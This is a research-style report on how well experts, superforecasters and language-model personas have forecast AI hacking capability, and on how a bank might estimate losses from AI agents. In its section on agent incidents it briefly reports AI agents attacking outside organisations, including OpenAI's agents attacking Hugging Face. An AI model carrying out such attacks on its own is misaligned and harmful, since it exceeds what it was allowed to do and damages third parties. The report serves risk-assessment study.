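Several of the panel's forecasts proved too low within months. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% was 5 of the 15 problems and that earlier models had already solved 3 between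 them, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The longest time horizon of any model was then 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

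Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Earlier that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at only 5% (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

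A list of forecasts that events have already proved wrong can exaggerate how bad the forecasters were. Suppose they give each of 100 events a 10% chance of happening within five years, and they are exactly right, so that two events happen each year. After one year, two questions have resolved "yes" and 98 are still open. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will find that every event the forecasters called unlikely happened. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found a visible effect of this bias in 2,018 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, although only 35 of them had deadlines after the researchers collected the data. The same bias may affect how we judge the 2054 forecast, since researchers may have made others that will prove too optimistic. It doesn't affect forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed date, because they resolve whether the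 score is high or low.

In one LEAP question, panellists forecast what share of their colleagues would later choose each description of AI progress. The institute at first reported the answers as probabilities of that progress, then corrected its wording. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these shares and probabilities can differ even for a perfect reasoner. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects the panel to agree afterwards on what happened, should think the most likely share of panellists choosing "rapid" is zero.

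### Forecasts of hacking ability

The clearest test of forecasts about cyber capability is AI Digest's survey for 2025, which had 421 forecasters, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. The best score on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles that SaferAI used, started at 35%. The median forecast was that it would reach 62% by the end of the year, but it reached 82%.

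Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely mistakes. Some argued only that the puzzles were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores might attract scrutiny.

Extending the trend also underestimated progress. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to frontier models' ratings on a public leaderboard over time, then an S-shaped curve from those ratings to benchmark scores. In February 2025 they predicted a score of 66% on Cybench for January 2026 using the best available agent software. They expected a model to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, that model had saturated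 the subset of Cybench tasks that Anthropic runs by February 2026, before the interval began. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out gains from letting models compute for longer on each task.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, Cybench at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, Cybench in January 2026 | 66% | 82% by the end of 2025 |
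| Pimpale and colleagues, date of 90% on Cybench | About December 2026 | February 2026 |
| AI Digest survey, OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium in 2025 | 60% chance | It did |

These misses may understate the error, because scores cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that several tests made Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 look similar because both models scored close to the maximum. But the version of Mythos released in April was much better at developing working exploits.

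The UK AI Security Institute delays reaching that ceiling by measuring the length of hacking tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled roughly every 8 months, a 2.8-fold increase each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, a 5.9-fold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, but it is unclear whether they started a faster trend or made a single jump.

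Forecasters made a similar mistake about biological weapons. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many doubted that models could give much practical help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI notes that this agrees with a Forecasting Research Institute study from earlier that year on AI-enabled biological risk, in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help. These errors were about what AI can do, so they don't test estimates of how often people will use it to start an epidemic.

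### Forecasts of agent incidents

Neither the AI Digest survey nor LEAP's survey of major AI risks included a question about whether agents would attack outside organisations on their own, which would have been much closer to the subject of this report. The LEAP survey closed on 10 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The closest question in that survey was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, and that cyberattacks were among the causes they mentioned most. A theft from one bank would be far too small to count. The panel also forecast that the FBI will report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and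 $31 billion if it is rapid. The figure for 2025 was nearly $21 billion. Once published, the 2026 total can be used to check the panel's forecast for cybercrime as a whole, but most cybercrime involves no agent.

The research firm Forrester came closer in *Predictions 2026*, predicting that a company's use of AI agents would cause a public breach that year. Agents did break into companies in 2026, but the best-documented cases happened in developers' tests, not in ordinary business use. Forrester also gave no probability, so its prediction can't be scored for calibration.

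The incidents of summer 2026 neither confirm nor refute anyone's published probability. An expert who now says they were predictable may be right, but the bank's analyst should ask for a forecast dated before they happened.

### Checking probabilities below 1%

Many people have made well-calibrated forecasts on ordinary questions about elections, wars and the economy. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) likewise found that pooling different subjects can hide large differences in calibration. Good average calibration across 12 subjects is therefore weak evidence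 that forecasts on a new subject will be well calibrated.

Small probabilities add a problem of arithmetic. If a forecaster gives each of n independent events a probability p, the expected number of events is n × p. To expect three events at 1 in 1,000, one needs:

n = 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 resolved forecasts

Even then, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events. If exactly three happened, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340, so the forecaster could still be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction.

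Few records are that long. The Metaculus data contained 435,259 forecasts of only 2,018 events, and 200 people's forecasts of the same election can be checked against only one outcome. If every event in the set had a 1 in 1,000 chance, about two would happen. Of the 178 resolved contracts from the prediction market Polymarket in *Winning by Peeking* (2026), 160 had prices of 55% or less. Those prices implied 60 events, and 50 happened. That fits a well-known bias in betting markets, where long shots win less often than their prices imply, but the sample was too small to establish the bias, even at probabilities far above 1%.

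A test that requires three expected losses would take 77 bank-years at the bank's annual probability of 3.9%, if losses at different banks were independent. At 1 in 1,000, it would take 3,000 bank-years, and agents would change long before a single bank could collect that much data. Observing 3,000 banks for one year would be faster, but a single flaw in software they share could then cause most of the losses.

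The choice of scoring rule affects how much small probabilities count. The Brier score squares the error. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

- the event happens: −ln(p)
- the event does not happen: −ln(1 − p)

Lower is better for both. The table compares three forecasters when the true chance of each event is 0.1%. The last two columns give each forecaster's expected total penalty over 3,000 questions, minus that of the forecaster who forecasts 0.1%.

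| Forecast | Brier penalty when an event happens | Log penalty when an event happens | Expected extra Brier penalty | Expected extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 | 0.24 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 | 0.0024 | 4.2 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. If a forecaster says 1 in 10,000 for each of 3,000 rare events whose true probability is 1 in 1,000, the error worsens their total score only slightly on average. Saying 70% instead of 60% on one ordinary event that then happens improves the total by 0.07, which is almost 30 times as large a change. The ordinary questions therefore decide the ranking in a tournament that mixes both kinds. Under the logarithmic score, the same change on the ordinary question improves the total by 0.15, while the error on the rare events worsens it by 4.2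 on average.

A bank that wants to detect estimates that are far too low should therefore use the logarithmic score, as long as nobody answers 0%, which would bring an infinite penalty if the event happened. But neither score can detect such estimates when no events happen. If 300 questions each have a true chance of 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that none of the events happens, and a forecaster who said 0.01% then beats one who said 0.1% on both scores. This partly explains why the "no change" rule did well in the 2022 tournament, where many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Always predicting that no AI agent will rob the bank will also score well in most years.

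### Generalists and specialists

Skilled generalists are used to expressing uncertainty as probabilities, start from how often similar things have happened, and haven't built their careers on the technology in question. Specialists, however, may know of a mechanism that makes the past a poor guide. For example, someone who trains AI models could have known in 2024 that current training methods work well for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as hacking puzzles.

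The data mostly suggest that specialists forecast AI benchmarks better than superforecasters do. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave the actual outcomes 2.5 times the probability that superforecasters did. When experts and superforecasters on LEAP disagree, the experts tend to predict more progress, and Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that its staff did particularly well on Cybench in the 2025 survey, and that two of them finished 10th and 16th out of 413.

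The lead is not consistent, however. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters, who are generalists, expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than its experts did. The researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a famous mathematical problem were specialists.

Knowing why AI should improve can also lead people to expect too much progress. Some respondents to the 2025 survey argued that coding tasks suit models trained to reason, and that companies work hard to raise their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right, but the median forecast was 88% and the actual score was 81%. One of the AI Futures Project's best forecasters did worst on the same test because they predicted too much progress. The group's scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025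 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress on its quantitative predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at 75%. A crowd on Metaculus forecast that the best SWE-bench Verified score in April 2026 would be 84.7%, close to the actual 83%.

Specialists have been worse at forecasting what AI does outside tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on real research work inside AI companies. The tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than the extrapolation implied. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people who follow AI closely have forecast its capabilities well, but politics, the economy and culture much less well. Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have tended to be too high, but revenue is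 a partial exception. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected the combined revenue of three leading companies to reach $16 billion a year, and it reached $30.4 billion.

The results support giving AI specialists only a little extra weight on what models will be able to do over the next year, because their lead in the tournament came largely from one surprise. The results give no reason to prefer specialists on how criminals will behave, which is a reason for the bank to add generalists to the incident responders and insurers who estimate the number of attempts.

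The analyst should also be careful about how far to raise the bank's estimate to account for forecasters' underestimate of Cybench scores. Suppose an expert had put the chance of access at 5% if the best model scored 62%, and at 7% if it scored 82%. Correcting the forecast from 62% to 82% raises the annual rate from 0.04 to 4 × 0.07 × 0.20 = 0.056, an increase of 40%. The larger uncertainty is in inferring a 7% chance of access to a bank from an 82% score on a set of puzzles, and no tournament has tested that inference.

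## Expert panels and language models on AI cyber risk

SaferAI's researchers have twice asked experts to judge what criminals could do with an AI model, given the hacking tasks it can solve. The first attempt covered one step of an attack, and the second covered a whole attack. Because experts are scarce and expensive, SaferAI and others have also asked language models the same questions.

### From hacking puzzles to malware

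Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to estimate a criminal group's chance of building and installing malware after tricking its way into a large American company. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. The researchers told the experts this figure and showed them five Cybench puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest one its AI could solve. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes on the easiest puzzle and five and a half hours on the hardest.

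The researchers invited 20 people. Seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, and the researchers then excluded two of them for misreading a question. The group's estimated chance of success was 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

The second range is wide mainly because the experts talked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group gave final answers of 55% to 60%, and the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group argued that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such a puzzle would help them a lot. The second argued that puzzles are isolated problems while real malware work is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Neither group had to answer the other's argument. The average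 of the five answers is 48%, which is not close to any of them, and it might have been different if the experts had been grouped differently.

Discussion led at least one expert to correct an odd answer, changing an estimate of 75% for the easiest puzzle to 30%. But it could not make up for gaps in the question. The experts wanted to know how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some participants also felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate each time. One expert resisted and lowered the estimate from 45% to 40% on the third puzzle, which had taken the fastest humans three times as long as the second but seemed to require tedious work rather than inventiveness.

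Murray and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning. They conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't close the gap, and they recommend tests closer to the real task, such as experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

Because of this gap, experts who agree about what the AI can do could still differ by more than half on the bank's risk. Going from 25% to 40% multiplies the chance of success by 1.6, and going from 25% to 65% multiplies it by 2.6. If the bank's 5% chance of access rose in the same proportions, it would become 8% or 13%, and the annual rate would rise from 0.04 to 0.064 or 0.104.

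### SaferAI's panel of nine

For its larger study, published in December 2025, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated ten factors in a ransomware attack on a small company by a team of about ten experienced hackers. Each factor had to be estimated at five levels of AI capability, defined by Cybench or BountyBench tasks. The IDEA format requires four answers per estimate, so each expert had to give 200 numbers in each of two rounds, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post about the project, reports that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

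The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. SaferAI points out that part of this could be arithmetic, since a probability of 25% can at most quadruple, while the number of groups has no upper limit. Either way, most of the uncertainty comes from the quantities, which for the bank means the number of attempts.

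SaferAI also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it measured the correlation between the width of the range they gave on each question and the distance of their best guess from the group's average. A correlation close to 1 means the expert gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts gave ranges about as wide when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed.

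A low score is worth discussing with the expert, but it does little to justify giving their estimates less weight. An incident responder who has just watched a new gang at work may have good reason to be confident in an unusual estimate. A high score doesn't show that an expert is accurate, since the whole group could be far from the truth.

Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline SaferAI had supplied, apparently ignoring it. Another gave the same answer for all five capability levels of one factor, which could be reasonable if the expert thought the benchmark was unrelated to that factor, but could also be fatigue from making 50 estimates. A coordinator can catch both cases with a form that flags them and requires a reason before the expert moves on.

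The authors of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incident data. The authors do think the results can help people compare risks and set priorities, for instance by showing which step stops most attacks. SaferAI measures this by taking the negative logarithm of each step's chance of success and dividing by the total for all the steps. For the bank:

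| Step | Chance of success | −ln(chance) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 5% | 3.00 | 65% |
| Reaching the payment system | 50% | 0.69 | 15% |
| Passing the approval checks | 50% | 0.69 | 15% |
| Loss reaches $1 million | 80% | 0.22 | 5% |

In the scenario that the human experts estimated, AI changed the order of these shares. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle for attackers than moving between machines, but with the best AI of late 2025, moving between machines was the bigger obstacle. A defender could act on that ranking even if every probability in the model were somewhat too high or too low, provided the errors were similar across the steps.

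### Simulating the experts

SaferAI had the resources to consult human experts on only one of its nine scenarios. For the other eight it used simulated experts, which are language models instructed to answer as a particular kind of specialist. The researchers wrote five specialist personas and gave each to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt supplied the baseline and told the model to break the benchmark task into steps, judge how hard they were, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied and give a final answer. SaferAI used only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials. A human expert then checked all the answers for implausible ones.

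SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the scenario that the nine humans had estimated:

- On probabilities, they were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away.
- On quantities, they were often lower, by up to 70%.
- On the total increase in risk due to AI, they were sometimes lower by a factor of more than ten.

The third gap can follow from the second. If estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack are each 55% too low, their product is 0.45³ = 0.09 of the correct value, an elevenfold error, even if every probability is right. If simulated experts gave figures 70% lower than the bank example's 200 groups and 20 attempts per group, the estimated number of attempts on the bank would fall from 4 a year to 60 × 6 / 1,000 = 0.36, and its estimated annual rate would fall from 0.04 to 0.0036.

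The close match on probabilities is also not very impressive, because humans and models started from the same baselines, and a probability that starts at 70% or 80% has little room to rise. Adding a few points to every baseline would also have produced estimates fairly close to the humans' estimates.

The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, and their ranges didn't widen consistently as the attacker's AI became more capable. Some gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one, although the prompt said that AI could solve both.

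In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a top state and ransomware against large companies, SaferAI's model implied that the AI of late 2025 had reduced the risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but the result also came from their replacing lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. Suppose the baseline best guess for some quantity is 4, with a range from 1 to 40. The average under the PERT formula is (1 + 16 + 40) / 6 = 9.5. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 5 but gives a range of 3 to 7, the average falls to 5, which lowers the estimated risk by almost half.

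This weakens the case for using the other eight scenarios even for comparisons. In those estimates, the number of attempts per group was never the factor that AI raised most. But simulated experts gave lower figures than humans for quantities and similar ones for probabilities, so that ranking may reflect how the simulated experts make estimates rather than how AI affects criminals.

### Scalable Delphi

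Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. Their full procedure is a Delphi study in which five language-model personas replace the experts, and another copy of the model mediates by summarising the answers between rounds.

Nobody can observe the true chance that a criminal with a given AI succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the personas on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a benchmark, showed the personas the other agents' scores and descriptions, and asked them to estimate the hidden score. They did this for every score on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym (a benchmark of 1,507 real software flaws), using a single round of estimates each time. For the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The table gives the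 average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Using the average of the other scores | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 12.3 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Cybench | 20.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| CyberGym | 16.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Memorization of the scores doesn't explain the result. When the researchers asked the models for Cybench scores without showing them any other scores, the errors were about three to four times as large. For agents whose scores were published after the models' training data ended, the errors were only slightly larger than on the full set.

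The personas' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz say readers should not treat them as calibrated confidence intervals. A bank that took its range from simulated experts would probably get one that was too narrow.

The researchers then withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, leaving only the numbers. The correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. It is negative because a guess made with no other information will be near the average of the visible scores, and that average is lower when the hidden score is high. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark barely helped.

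So the models were mostly using what they knew about other AI models. One persona, for instance, placed GPT-4o below two versions of Claude and above a small OpenAI model, and picked a number in between. That takes skill, but not the same skill as estimating how many criminals will attack banks. Part of the high correlation on BountyBench came from an even easier pattern to predict, that agents fix flaws far more often than they find them. Among scores for the same type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

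An error of 5 percentage points is a good result for a score of 60%, but it is larger than the bank's entire annual probability of 3.9%. The test also mostly involved filling gaps between known scores. The largest miss on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, which is always the situation when estimating risk from next year's AI.

GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, two open-weight models from early 2026, forecast about as accurately as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with average errors of 4.0 to 6.3 points. All three benchmarks were already public when the two newer models came out. Llama 4 Maverick, an older model and the only one of the five without extended reasoning, did clearly worse on Cybench. The test may be too easy to separate good forecasters from very good ones.

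### Where simulated and human experts part

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the two SaferAI studies with simulated experts. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of the more worried human group by 5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 13. The two human groups differed by 17 points.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts again followed the humans on probabilities and parted from them on quantities. These are the median final answers for the most capable AI:

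| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Claude Opus 4.1's total is 13 times the humans' and 19 times GPT-5.1's. In SaferAI's own study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower figures than the humans. Simulated experts therefore share no bias on quantities that an analyst could correct by multiplying all their estimates by the same number.

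The written explanations don't help an analyst choose between the totals. Both models' explanations included the same limits on growth, such as police action and a crowded ransomware market, but their estimates were very different. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 human and simulated explanations by the kinds of argument they contained. These accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the estimates after controlling for respondent and question. GPT-5.1's explanations were also three times as long as the humans', and an analyst should not treat that length as evidence of knowledge.

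One disagreement between the human experts and the models came from the wording of a question. SaferAI's sheet for the ransom question stated that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The experts were meant to estimate the average among victims who pay, and the humans did. With each model, four of the five personas started instead from the average over all victims, 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000 for the least capable AI. The largest gap in SaferAI's comparison was 70%, the same as the gap between $165,000 and $550,000, so the same ambiguity may have affected SaferAI's simulated experts.

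The second round made this worse for Claude Opus 4.1. The one persona that had read the question as intended cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the average of $254,000 in the mediator's summary. The matching GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and explained that the others had probably mixed two quantities. A human panel can fail in the same way, so a facilitator should ask each person what they think the question means before anyone revises a number.

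The bank's analyst could easily write a question with the same flaw. In the running example, losses of at least $1 million average $3 million, and an agent that gets in causes such a loss 20% of the time. An expert asked for "the average loss from an intrusion" might answer $3 million or, counting the intrusions that cost nothing, $600,000. If the model then applies the 20% to the $600,000 again, the expected annual loss is $24,000 instead of $120,000.

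### What agreement proves

Five personas don't provide five independent expert opinions. On the ransomware questions, the choice of language model affected the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round, two personas using the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. On the malware question, replacing all the security specialists with identical "superforecasters" changed the average answers by only 2 to 3 points.

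Adding personas therefore reduces error only slightly. If 80% of the variance in each persona's error comes from the shared language model, five personas reduce the typical error to 92% of one persona's, and a hundred reduce it to 90%. Close agreement after the second round does not indicate confidence. Lorenz and Fritz suggest judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the differences between language models.

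Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence, but those models were trained on much of the same text, including the threat reports and news stories that human experts read and write. Both SaferAI studies came out after the training data for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, so these models can't have copied the panels' answers. They could still have repeated the profession's common assumptions, and if those are wrong, humans and models will agree on a wrong number. For example, top human and AI forecasters both underestimated AI's chance of solving a famous mathematical problem in 2026.

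Simulated experts that match human experts may still be inaccurate, because the human estimates haven't been shown to be right. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop found simulated experts promising, but considered calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved problem and the human baseline uncertain. On the malware question, the two human groups disagreed, so a simulated panel can't match both.

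People can also agree on the overall risk for different reasons. In the GovAI survey on computer worms, Halstead and Righetti broadly agreed with the median expert and the median superforecaster on the size of the risk, but the three disagreed sharply about how willing states were to attack and how capable mid-level criminals were. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, in which case the agreement could disappear if one of those inputs changed.

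Disagreement has been the more useful result so far, because it exposed a badly worded question and showed which factors' estimates depend most on who is answering. It can also be obtained quickly and cheaply. Lorenz and Fritz's run of the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11. The bank's analyst could give a draft questionnaire to two or three language models, read how each interpreted the questions, and fix the wording before paying any human respondents. The analyst could also use the models to repeat an estimate when new evidence arrives, as long as someone checks the size of the change. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 a few recent years of ice-sheet measurements, its median forecasts of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%, even for the year 2300. They don't claim that a change of that size was justified.

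The bank can use simulated experts as a second opinion on two parts of its main estimate, the chance of access and the payment checks. They are a poor source for the number of attempts, the input the bank most needs help with.

### When models outgrow the benchmark

By March 2026, Cybench's public results listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 93%, with about three of the 40 puzzles unsolved. Five months earlier, SaferAI had treated 55% as the state of the art.

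BountyBench had more room for scores to rise, but mainly in finding flaws. The 12.5% that SaferAI used was the share of flaws that the best agent found by itself. In the December 2025 results that Lorenz and Fritz used, the best agents could already exploit 67.5% of the flaws and fix 90%. Scores on CyberGym had reached 66.6% by March 2026, up from 25% for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the previous summer. An analyst who chose CyberGym as a replacement today might have to replace it within a year.

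An estimate tied to a benchmark stops changing once models have nearly solved the benchmark. Suppose the bank's experts had put the chance of access at 8% for an AI that solves every Cybench puzzle. Once models reach that level, the bank's annual rate stays at 4 × 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.064, however much better the next model is. The malware study has the same problem. Its range of 40–65% was for an AI that was hypothetical in March 2025 but existed a year later. That makes the estimate easier to check, if anyone can collect data on how often criminals' malware works, but useless for distinguishing this year's risk from next year's.

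The human part of the estimate also goes out of date. SaferAI's baselines come mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely. SaferAI also assumes that attackers can use the AI without safeguards, so its estimates will be too high for attackers who can't bypass those safeguards.

In the comments on SaferAI's post, a critic doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the impact of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its approach. It is working on adding other indicators, including simulated company networks, transcripts of what models do, and incident trackers. Experiments that give people AI tools would be a more direct test, but they can only be run on models that already exist. Experts can also give estimates for models that haven't been built yet.

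The bank could tie its estimates to a measure with no maximum score, such as the length of hacking task that models can complete reliably. Its analyst might ask for the chance of access if that length were 10, 40, 160 or 640 hours. The levels should extend well beyond the current one. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow from 10 hours to 40 in just over nine months, so a questionnaire that stopped at 40 would be out of date before the bank's forecast year ended.

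## Testing an estimate before the event happens

The bank has to decide what to spend on defences long before anyone can tell whether its estimate was right, and one year without a loss would be little evidence either way. But the analyst can look for faults in the estimate sooner. The quickest checks take an afternoon with a spreadsheet, and the slowest take a year or more. All of them are better at exposing a bad estimate than at confirming a good one, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

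### Checking that the numbers fit together

Probabilities for related events limit one another. Suppose the bank's panel gives these average answers (invented, like the bank's other figures):

| Event | Panel's answer |
|---|---|
| An agent gets into the bank in 2027 | 10% |
| A loss of at least $1 million follows, if an agent gets in | 20% |
| A loss of at least $1 million in 2027 | 4% |
| A loss of at least $1 million in 2027 through ransomware | 5% |
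| A loss of at least $10 million in 2027 | 3% |
| A loss of at least $1 million in 2027 or 2028 | 4.5% |

These answers have problems that are hard to see when each is read alone. Ransomware losses can't be more likely than losses of every kind, because they are only some of them. Multiplying the first two answers gives 2%, half of the panel's direct answer. The 3% would mean that three quarters of losses above $1 million also exceed $10 million. Their average would then be at least 0.75 × $10 million + 0.25 × $1 million = $7.75 million, but the bank's model uses $3 million. The last answer breaks no rule of probability, but it leaves only a 0.5% chance that a first loss comes in 2028, and few experts would expect the risk to fall by almost 90% in a year.

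Real forecasters make such mistakes. Gomez and colleagues found that participants' direct forecasts of other people's decisions tended not to match the forecasts implied by their own answers about the parts.

A panel's average estimates can also be inconsistent with one another even when each expert's own estimates are consistent, because the average of products usually differs from the product of averages, as it did for the bank's linked factors. The analyst should therefore check each expert's answers separately.

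Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure incoherence by the profit that a bettor could make from it whatever happens. For a forecast p that an event happens and a forecast q that it doesn't, the measure is:

incoherence = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The score is zero when p and q add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% score 0.01, which the researchers count as a failure. Answers of 4% and 99% also score 0.01, so a three-point error near zero scores the same as a ten-point error near 50%.

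The researchers applied ten such rules to language models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the tests in which the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Models that handled conditional probabilities consistently also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news stories. Part of the correlation exists because stronger models do both things better. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them coherent did not reliably make them more accurate, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the tests. If the bank's panel puts the chance of access ten times too low, every figure calculated from it will also be too low, but the figures will still be consistent with each other.

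### Changing the evidence, the wording and the panel

The next test is to change the evidence the experts see. Lorenz and Fritz say that any reliable method must be sensitive to evidence. Adding relevant evidence should move an estimate in the right direction, and removing it should move the estimate back towards an uninformed guess.

The bank's analyst could ask the panel to estimate the chance of access, then ask again after telling them that an agent run by hired testers got in on 3 of 40 attempts. The estimate should rise from 5% to about 6.7%, according to the earlier calculation. If the experts don't change their estimate, or raise it to 30%, the analyst needs to find out why. The implied chance of a loss should stay the same whether the question says "suffer a loss" or "avoid a loss", and whatever order the questions come in. Eight experts are too few to test several wordings, but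 the analyst can try them on the bank's own security staff first.

An expert can adjust an estimate correctly for new evidence and still have started from the wrong level. Going from 0.5% to 0.67% is the same proportional change as going from 5% to 6.7%.

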